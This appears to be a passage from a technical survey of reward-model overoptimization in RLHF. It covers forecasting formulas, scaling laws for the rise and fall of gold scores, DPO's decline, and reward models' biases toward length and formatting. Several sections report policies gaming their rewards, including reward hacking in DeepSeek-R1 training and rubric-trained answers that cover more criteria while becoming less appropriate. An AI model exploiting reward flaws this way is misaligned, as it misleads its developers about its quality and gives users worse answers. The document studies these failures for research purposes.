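Choi and colleagues use a small set of rated responses to forecast how much human ratings will rise under gentle optimization. Their method is called PACE, for Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion. For small d, it approximates the gain by

gain ≈ A√d + Bd,

with

A = √2·Cov(J, r)/σ_r and B = E[J̄Z²] − (2/3)·E[J̄Z]·E[Z³].

J̄ is the gold score minus its average, and Z is the proxy score in standard deviations from its average.

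The alignment coefficient, A, gives the initial rise. Since Cov(J, r) is ρσ_Jσ_r, A equals √2·ρσ_J, and A√d is exactly the gain when J and r are jointly normal. PACE therefore shows that the normal formula also approximates the gain well for other distributions when d is small enough. Because A divides by σ_r, the proxy need not use the same scale as the human ratings.

The curvature coefficient, B, corrects the forecast as optimization gets stronger. Its first part, E[J̄Z²], is negative if responses with extreme proxy scores, high or low, tend to be worse than average. This happens when quality rises with the proxy score but levels off near the top. The second part corrects for the effect of skewness on the KL divergence. It is negative if the proxy scores have a long right tail and positive if they have a long left tail. If the two scores are jointly normal, both parts are zero.

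The formula comes from an expansion in the strength of the tilt, s = σ_r/β. When s is small, the gold gain is approximately E[J̄Z]s + ½E[J̄Z²]s², and the divergence d, as before, is approximately s²/2 + E[Z³]s³/3. Solving for s in terms of d gives s ≈ √(2d) − (2/3)E[Z³]d. Substituting this into the gold gain and dropping higher powers of d gives A√d + Bd.

### Equal correlations with different gains

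A correlation summarizes all responses, including the bad ones that optimization makes rare. Suppose two reward models have normally distributed scores, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold score, which has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average gold score, relative to the overall average, of responses at three levels of the proxy score.

| Reward model | Proxy score 2σ_r below average | Average proxy score | Proxy score 2σ_r above average |
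|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Y | −1.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Model X follows the straight line 0.5Z, and model Y follows the curve 0.5Z − 0.2(Z² − 1). Y is better at identifying bad responses but worse at distinguishing good from excellent ones. Both have A = 0.71, but B is 0 for X and −0.4 for Y. At d = 0.1, tilting by X raises the gold score by 0.22 and tilting by Y raises it by 0.18. At d = 0.5, the gains are 0.50 for X and 0.30 for Y.

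Choi and colleagues found a milder case with two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. They compared the models' scores for 1,600 summaries with human ratings of coherence. The models had nearly the same A, 0.260 and 0.262, and therefore nearly the same correlation with the ratings. B was 0.009 for Skywork and −0.051 for ArmoRM. In tests on held-out summaries at d = 0.10, the gains on a five-point scale were 0.080 points for Skywork and 0.077 for ArmoRM. The difference has the expected sign but is very small, and the uncertainty intervals for the two values of B overlap. Curvature can have little effect at such a low divergence.

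### Tests on human ratings

Testing PACE requires several ratings of each item, because a single rating cannot serve as both proxy and gold. Choi and colleagues used three such datasets:

- SummEval has 1,600 summaries that five crowd workers and three experts rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- The machine-translation data come from WMT, an annual translation competition, and include only items with repeated ratings.
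- OpenMEVA has human ratings of machine-written stories.

In each dataset, one person's ratings served as the proxy score, and the average of the other raters' scores served as the gold score. A fourth test, on the SummEval summaries, used scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the proxy and the human average as the gold score.

They estimated A and B from a random 30% of the items and forecast the gain on the other 70%. To find the actual gain, they reweighted that 70% by proxy score and averaged the gold scores. They repeated this with 50 random splits for each combination of proxy and gold score.

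The table gives the average absolute errors at d = 0.10. Each dataset has its own rating scale, so errors are comparable only within a row. The last column uses σ_J²/σ_r·√(2d), the formula for a proxy with independent errors, which requires only the spreads of the two scores.

| Test | Actual gain | Error of A√d + Bd | Error of A√d alone | Error assuming independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
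| SummEval, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translation, human proxy | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human proxy | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The full forecast had the lowest error in all four tests, between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. A forecast of no gain would have had an error of 100%.

The formula that assumes independent errors was much less accurate. For GPT-4o, its error was more than twice the actual gain, so forecasting no gain would have been better. The formula does not account for whether the proxy gives high scores to the right responses. When Choi and colleagues randomly shuffled the proxy scores among the items, both the actual gain and A fell to zero, but the formula still predicted a large gain.

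On SummEval, the human raters' errors also correlated negatively with the gold score, which made the formula predict too much gain. Part of this correlation is an artifact of errors in the gold score, which averages only two to four ratings. When an item's gold score is too high, the proxy will seem to underrate it.

Across the four qualities, the median correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human ratings was 0.33. Typically, 15% of the summaries in GPT-4o's top tenth were also in the human top tenth, compared with 10% for a random choice. If the two sets of scores were jointly normal, a tilt with d = 0.10 would win 62% of comparisons according to GPT-4o and 54% according to people.

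The value of B is less certain than the success of the full forecast suggests. Adding B reduced the average error at d = 0.10 by 8% to 44%, but it typically made up only 3% to 13% of the predicted gain. Averaged over the tested divergences, the full forecast beat A√d alone on just 56% to 67% of the splits. In a quarter to a half of the splits, the uncertainty interval for B included zero. A few extreme proxy scores can also ruin the estimate. When Choi and colleagues gave 1% of the items in the story dataset proxy scores 8 standard deviations too high, the estimates of B no longer resembled the original ones.

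A simpler method, fitting a curve of the form a√d + bd directly to the reweighted calibration items, gave nearly the same errors as PACE's formula. The formula's advantage is that it explains the curve through correlation, curvature and skewness.

### From rated items to a trained policy

The tests cover only small amounts of optimization on a fixed pool of items. The main comparisons stop at d = 0.10, while choosing the better of two responses already produces a divergence of 0.19 when there are no ties. Choi and colleagues found that only four of 2,101 best-of-n cases fell within the tested range. All four had n = 2 and a rater who had given most of the summaries the top score. A negative B therefore indicates diminishing returns near the starting policy, but it doesn't justify extrapolating to the point where quality peaks.

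Coefficients estimated on one kind of text don't always transfer to another. After standardizing the scores, Choi and colleagues used the average SummEval coefficients to forecast gains on the story dataset. The error was 0.130, compared with 0.017 when they estimated the coefficients from the stories. A new reward model or judge prompt also requires new estimates. If 300 responses already have one rating each, rating them again takes only 300 more judgments. But the method needs numerical ratings, and Choi and colleagues have not validated it for the pairwise choices that most preference datasets contain.

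Choi and colleagues also tested the forecast on a policy that changes through training, using their DPO run, which achieved about half the ideal tilt's gain. They generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used the Skywork reward model to pick the best and the worst. This gave 968 usable pairs for DPO training. They used "silver" scores from a different reward model, built by the OpenAssistant project, in place of human ratings.

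The gain was measured on 32 stored responses from the original model to each of 200 new prompts. Each response was reweighted by how much more or less probable DPO had made it, and the result was compared with an ideal tilt of the same responses at the same divergence.

| Average over three training seeds | Gain in silver score |
|---|---|
| Ideal tilt by the Skywork score | 0.042 |
| Forecast from A√d + Bd | about 0.038 |
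| DPO policy | 0.021 |

The forecast was close to the ideal gain of 0.042 but nearly twice what DPO achieved. Since gains grow roughly with √d, an ideal tilt could have matched DPO's gain with about a quarter of the divergence. DPO probably fell short partly because training also shifts probability between responses with the same proxy score, which adds to the divergence without raising the score. This shortfall is in addition to the loss from selection on error, because the ideal gain already reflects the differences between the two reward models.

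The average divergence was only 0.04, and no person rated any of the responses. The experiment did not score new responses from the trained policy, so it could not detect changes in quality outside the 32 stored responses to each prompt.

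## When further optimization lowers real preference

If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal, more optimization always raises the gold score, though by less than the proxy score suggests. With real reward models, the gold score can rise at first and later fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

### A rare response with too high a score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses. True acceptability is the probability that a response is good enough for the user.

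| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, perhaps a confident tone. The feature's value is 0.2 in the good response, 0.3 in the fair one and 1.0 in the poor one.

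The proxy looks reliable on responses from the starting policy. Its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. When two sampled responses differ, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time, and it errs only on pairs that include the poor response.

The next table shows what an exponential tilt by the proxy score does as β, the strength of the KL penalty, gets smaller.

| β | KL divergence | Good / fair / poor | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
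|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 49% / 49% / 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 89% / 5% / 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 31% / 0% / 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The good response scores 0.14 points higher than the fair one, but the poor response scores only 0.02 higher than the good one. A gentle tilt therefore mainly replaces fair responses with good ones. At β = 0.05, the tilt raises the poor response's probability relative to the good one's by a factor of only e^0.4, or about 1.5. At β = 0.005, the factor is e^4, or about 55. As β decreases, true acceptability peaks at 0.86 when β is about 0.035 and drops below its starting value when β is about 0.008.

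Best-of-n has the same problem. The average true acceptability is 0.84 with four samples but falls to 0.47 with 100, because the poor response then appears at least once 87% of the time.

Under an exponential tilt, the average gold score changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of the gold and proxy scores under the current policy. The covariance starts positive because most of the variation is between the good and fair responses, which the proxy ranks correctly. Once the fair response's probability is close to zero, most of the variation is between the good and poor responses, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order, so the covariance becomes negative and the gold score falls.

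Optimizing a proxy that looks good at first can therefore lower real preference if some responses are rare under the starting policy, score near the top and are worse than their scores suggest. Because these responses are rare, they have little effect on the initial correlation. Gans separates the tilt into one factor for true quality and another for the spurious feature. At β = 0.005, the quality factor multiplies the odds of the good response over the poor one by e^60, but the spurious factor divides them by e^64.

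Gans recommends a larger β when the reward may be wrong. If there is enough computing time, he prefers to keep the policy's responses varied and select among them for each request, because the developer can then change the selection rule without retraining. The best-of-100 result shows that this doesn't help if the selection rule has the same error as the reward.

### Errors in the tail

The scores in Gans's example never exceed 0.64, which limits how much reward the policy can get from an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines heavy-tailed errors, which have no such limit.

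Suppose the chance that a response from the starting policy has a proxy score above t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the old one 99.9% of the time, and the other 0.1% of the time it gives a response that scores above a million. Its average proxy score is then at least about 1,000 points higher, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 0.001 × log(10^18), or about 0.04. If the million-point scores come from errors in the proxy, real quality hardly changes.

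When reward scores have a heavy enough tail, a model can raise its average reward without limit while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero, by giving ever higher-scoring responses ever less often. A KL penalty cannot prevent this. If scores are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain is at most σ√(2·KL), or 0.29 points at a divergence of 0.042.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more real utility than the starting policy, but when the errors are light-tailed, the optimal policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the penalty weakens. The paper also reports a search for the highest scores that existing reward models give. The results were consistent with light tails, so the paper's warning applies mainly to future sources of reward.

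An ordinary decline can occur even with light tails. Gans's scores are bounded, but true acceptability still falls because the proxy's error is largest for the worst response.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends more on a proxy's accuracy among high-value responses than on its average error over all responses. In Gans's example, lowering the poor response's score from 0.64 to 0.40 removes the decline, although the change affects only 2% of the starting policy's responses. Lowering the fair response's score from 0.48 to 0.30 would affect 49% of them but would not change where strong optimization ends. Developers who check only responses they already know to be good would miss this error, so they also need to check the poor responses that the proxy ranks near the top.

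### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall systematically in 2022, scoring responses with their gold reward model. In their main experiments, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of different sizes. They trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons in which the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred.

They wrote the gold gain as a function of d = √KL. (In the previous section, d was the divergence itself.) For best-of-n, the curve that fit was

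R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon·d),

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it was

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL·log d).

The coefficients α and β are fitted, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The α term gives the initial gain, which is proportional to √KL for best-of-n, as in the small-divergence formula. The β term describes how the gain weakens and eventually reverses.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that d, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. A policy can therefore move well past the peak and still be better than the model it started from, so a win over the supervised baseline does not prove that training stopped at the right time.

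The evidence for the best-of-n formula goes beyond a good fit, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. They are more cautious about the reinforcement learning formula, which has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so probably fails for very small changes. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies had smaller β coefficients, so their gold scores stayed higher under strong optimization. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit proxies of every size. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

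Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random errors in the proxy reduce the gain at every level of optimization, so α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score. They attribute the later fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the policy to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps.

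### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not help in these experiments. When Gao and colleagues varied it during PPO training, the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy reached. At the same divergence, a penalized run had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized run but no better gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping an unpenalized run early.

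The penalty can still help keep a policy from moving too far. But it did not produce a better policy at any given divergence, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO's capped steps also slow the policy's movement, even without an explicit penalty.

The same divergence can also reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given score, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. A divergence limit that suits best-of-n may therefore be wrong for PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

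### Decline without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO has this problem too, even though it never optimizes against the scores of a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of the penalty strength β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones from the dataset.

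They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same implicit reward margin. IPO penalizes the squared distance of the margin from a fixed target, and SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. For all three, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after only 25% of one pass through the data, then got worse while the divergence kept growing.

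The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Because larger models held up better, overoptimization probably does not explain why DPO's lead over the supervised baseline shrank in the ORPO experiments, where DPO looked weakest on the largest model.

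The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in √KL, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rates, but don't show which formula is right.

The usual training statistics did not predict the drop in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either the loss or the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. For IPO, the relationship was weak and came entirely from differences between model sizes.

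They trace the decline to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two judgments, one for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always gives C, a response nobody has judged, and gives A and B equally rarely.

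Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies can fit them equally well. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO, IPO and SLiC all move substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. Offline DPO doesn't score such new responses during training, whereas classic RLHF scores them with a reward model, though possibly badly.

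In the summarization experiments, the win rate at first improved as the probability of preferred responses fell, and got worse only after that probability had fallen too far. A drop in this probability therefore doesn't by itself mean that training is failing.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the effect with a simple formula. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Aouad and colleagues propose one. The largest possible gain grows roughly as

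√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

Their mathematical model treats alignment as choosing from a large set of responses. Each has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about the scores, so it averages μ. The limit from K is the familiar σ√(2K). The limit from M takes a few more steps:

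1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those gives an average score of μ.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, which is the largest lead over μ among the compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, or zero if none is above μ.
3. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these responses, where R is a response's gold score. On average, there are at most 2pM of them, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
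4. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the average of Z is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives a gain of at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
5. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof covers every method of using the comparisons, so a better reward model or training algorithm cannot exceed the limit within this theoretical model. The limit also holds when the labels are noisy.

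Suppose p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 2.6, so divergence beyond 2.6 cannot raise the limit on the gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the threshold is 8.7. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the highest possible gain from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the divergence budget in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to log n − 1, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

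The advice gives a growth rate more than an exact setting. The value of p is unknown for real datasets because it represents how well comparisons on one prompt inform choices on another. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses and ranks them. When K and the amount of data are large, its gain is about σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit, but the useful divergence is only about half as large. In best-of-n, n might therefore need to grow only with the square root of M.

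The theory predicts that the average gain in gold score reaches a ceiling but never falls with further optimization, because the proxy in the construction is the expected gold score given the comparisons. The gain can fall only if the proxy represents the data inaccurately or extrapolates badly, as trained reward models can.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which Nvidia built on Llama 3.3, as the gold model. It labeled pairs of responses that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written to 1,000 user prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

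For each proxy, they then tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They did the same with an exponential tilt of the stored responses. In some experiments they also added noise by drawing each label from its Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

The table shows how well four formulas fit the peak gold gains for best-of-n. Each value is R², the share of the variation between proxies that the formula explains.

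| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Across all ten combinations of proxy size, labels and method, R² for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The results clearly favor a logarithmic law over growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. The two are hard to distinguish because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is nearly linear in log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and the statistical tests found no difference. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favored √log M.

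The gold-score distributions for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined had a longer left tail, so the fit does not depend on the theory's normality assumption holding exactly. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with policies that change through training.

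### Attempts to delay the decline

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated what their reinforcement learning curve implies if a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model and the same coefficients. The final gold gain is β_RL·d·log k higher than with a single round. Two rounds therefore add 0.69·β_RL·d, while going from three rounds to four adds only 0.29·β_RL·d. Retraining reduces the loss described by the β term but not the loss from random error in the α term.

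*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this approach in simulations, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimization weakened with each round as the reward models' scores moved closer to the gold scores, but improvement began to level off after three rounds. The leveling off matches the logarithm in the formula, at least qualitatively. Restarting each round from the original policy instead of the latest one was the most robust method, although it limits how far the policy can improve.

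Another approach changes the objective. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true scores lie within a set distance of the proxy's. Standard robust optimization maximizes the lowest average score possible under that assumption. Their method instead minimizes the largest possible regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the true scores.

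In Gans's example, suppose the errors can add up to 0.1 points. Setting aside the starting probabilities, a policy that follows the proxy always gives the poor response, for an average acceptability of 0.40. The regret method gives the poor response 60% of the time and the good one 40%, which raises the average to 0.60. It mixes the two because their proxy scores are too close for the order to be reliable, but it still favors the response with the higher proxy score.

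In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the highest gold score during training was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. Standard robust optimization reached only 0.79, so too much caution about the proxy can lower the gold score more than overoptimization does.

### Declines outside the synthetic experiments

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the large-scale training of an open reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reports reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward, during training with a reward model for helpfulness. According to the paper, the resulting mismatch with human intent can lower performance on complex reasoning tasks. Task performance is a different measure from human preference, but it doesn't depend on whether a second preference model agrees with the first.

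Similar declines appear when developers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is usually the sum of the points assigned to the criteria met. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of ten minor details. An answer with every detail but no warning gets 10 points, while one with the warning and four details gets 9.

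*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training exploits this kind of trade. After training, the policies covered more of the rubric, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. In medicine and dialogue, changing how the criteria were combined, without changing their wording, was enough to affect the decline. When answers had to satisfy groups of criteria jointly, they became more appropriate without covering less of the rubric. The judge was a language model calibrated against physicians, and the test covered only single answers, not whole consultations.

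*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something. After training, policies met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about what to avoid, down from 51.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims, but the analysis does not prove that the rubric's imbalance caused the errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when test prompts differ from training prompts, rubric training also produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described.

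### When the gold score is also a model

Most of the measured curves take the gold score from a reward model, which may be wrong in the same way as the proxy. Suppose a gold model in Gans's example also overrated the poor response, scoring it 0.95 instead of 0.4. As β fell to 0.005, an experiment using that gold model would show steady improvement, with the average gold score rising from 0.75 to 0.93, while true acceptability fell from 0.74 to 0.55.

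Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors and that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Either problem could mean that human preference starts to decline earlier than the curves suggest. The decline could also start later than they suggest, because strong optimization produces responses that are unfamiliar to the gold model as well, and the model may give low scores to some that people would like.

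The objection weakens the numbers more than the basic finding. In a synthetic experiment, the gold model labels the proxy's training data, so a falling gold score shows that optimizing against a proxy can move a policy away from the judgments the proxy was trained to predict. People label less consistently than a fixed model, and there is no reason to think that a proxy trained on their choices would avoid this problem. But the divergence at which the gold score peaks depends on the proxy, the data and the training method, so a developer cannot take a safe limit from a published curve.

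Other kinds of judge found the declines in DPO win rates, reasoning performance and medical appropriateness, so an error specific to one gold model probably doesn't explain all of them. But language models still judged the DPO summaries (GPT-4) and the medical answers. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier user studies of overoptimization but did not collect human judgments themselves.

Finding the point in training where human preference peaks would require people to compare responses from successive stages. Policies near the peak differ so little that telling them apart can take thousands of comparisons.

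## Where reward models misjudge the responses that alignment produces

Alignment changes the responses that the reward model scores. Developers train a reward model on comparisons between responses from earlier policies, then use it to score responses from a policy that is being trained to get higher scores. The reward-model generalization gap, as *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it, is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on responses like its training data and how well it predicts them on responses from the optimized policy.

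In Gans's example with the good, fair and poor responses, this gap appears even though the reward model doesn't change. The proxy's accuracy on pairs of different responses is 92% under the starting policy, 48% after the exponential tilt with β = 0.05, and almost zero with β = 0.005. It falls because the proxy ranks only pairs of a good and a fair response correctly, and those pairs become rare. At β = 0.05, the average response is still better than at the start, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself mean that quality has fallen.

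Rafailov and colleagues describe two common explanations for reward exploitation. One is that the responses are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The other is that the data contains misleading patterns, such as a link between length and quality.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar responses. They tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on preferences between English summaries, then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

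They also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80% has no calibration error. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the groups' gaps, weighted by group size.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
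| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced random words. When responses were only slightly altered, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they were badly garbled, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original responses.

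A policy in training is more likely to produce slightly unusual responses than garbled ones, so the overconfidence result is more relevant. But neither translation nor random edits reproduce the changes that alignment makes.

Later studies tested reward models on unfamiliar responses from other language models. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and measured their agreement with a gold reward model, ArmoRM, on new prompts. For an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, Kendall's τ was 0.705 on responses from the same 17 models, which means it ordered about 85% of pairs as ArmoRM did. On responses from four other models, τ was 0.587, or about 79% of pairs.

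*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested a shift closer to the one that alignment produces. It evaluated reward models on responses from Llama 3 8B models, including one trained with several rounds of DPO, using preference labels from GPT-4. DPO's implicit reward was consistently less accurate than an explicit reward model on these responses and on prompts from a new source, so replacing a separate reward model with the implicit one doesn't solve the problem of misjudged responses.

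Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested how reward models trained on one preference dataset perform on another. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained this way on HelpSteer3 matched 75.7% of that dataset's held-out labels. It matched only 54.4% of the labels in Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which is little better than chance.

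The weak labels account for only part of the drop. A model trained on HelpSteer3's original human labels was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reached 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful, so training on HelpSteer3 instead lowered accuracy by 11.7 points even with human labels. This loss averaged 5.2 points across all the dataset pairs that Le and colleagues tested, and ordinary training on weak labels added another 1.2 points.

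HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens and Anthropic Helpful's average 56, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and their instructions to annotators. Some of the errors may therefore be disagreements between two groups of annotators about what a good response is. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

Penalizing the reward model for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model reduced the drop. With weak labels, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on HelpSteer3 from 75.7% to 77.6%. It did not always help. In the same transfer with Qwen models, the larger model scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that had labeled its data.

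### Length, formatting and tone

A reward model can also go wrong by learning a feature that often accompanies good responses but does not make them good. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in preference data and in the verdicts of reward models and AI judges.

In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. Whether the preferred response is longer can depend on the task. Le and colleagues report that it is longer in only 34% to 43% of the pairs in three harmlessness datasets. If a reward model learned from helpfulness data to prefer longer responses, that preference would be wrong more often than right on these datasets.

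These comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one feature, because a better language model may write longer answers, use more lists and also make fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed each feature from 200 responses that contained it, so that the two versions of a response differed only in that feature. A judge that ignores the feature should pick each version half the time.

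The table compares the human votes with the results for GPT-4 Turbo and two reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM. The last three columns show how often each judge favored the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

| Feature | Human votes: share of preferred / rejected responses | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| List | 38.8% / 31.7% | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
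| Emoji | 0.7% / 0.6% | 86.8% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% / 15.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Link | 1.2% / 1.1% | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Opening such as "Sure" | 7.3% / 6.5% | 88.8% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favored every feature. Its win and tie counts for lists work out to 71%, not 75.8%, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The reward models also favored bold text, but not emojis or exclamation marks. ArmoRM, which Hong, Lee and colleagues used as the gold model in their experiments, scored the bold version higher in 98% of the pairs.

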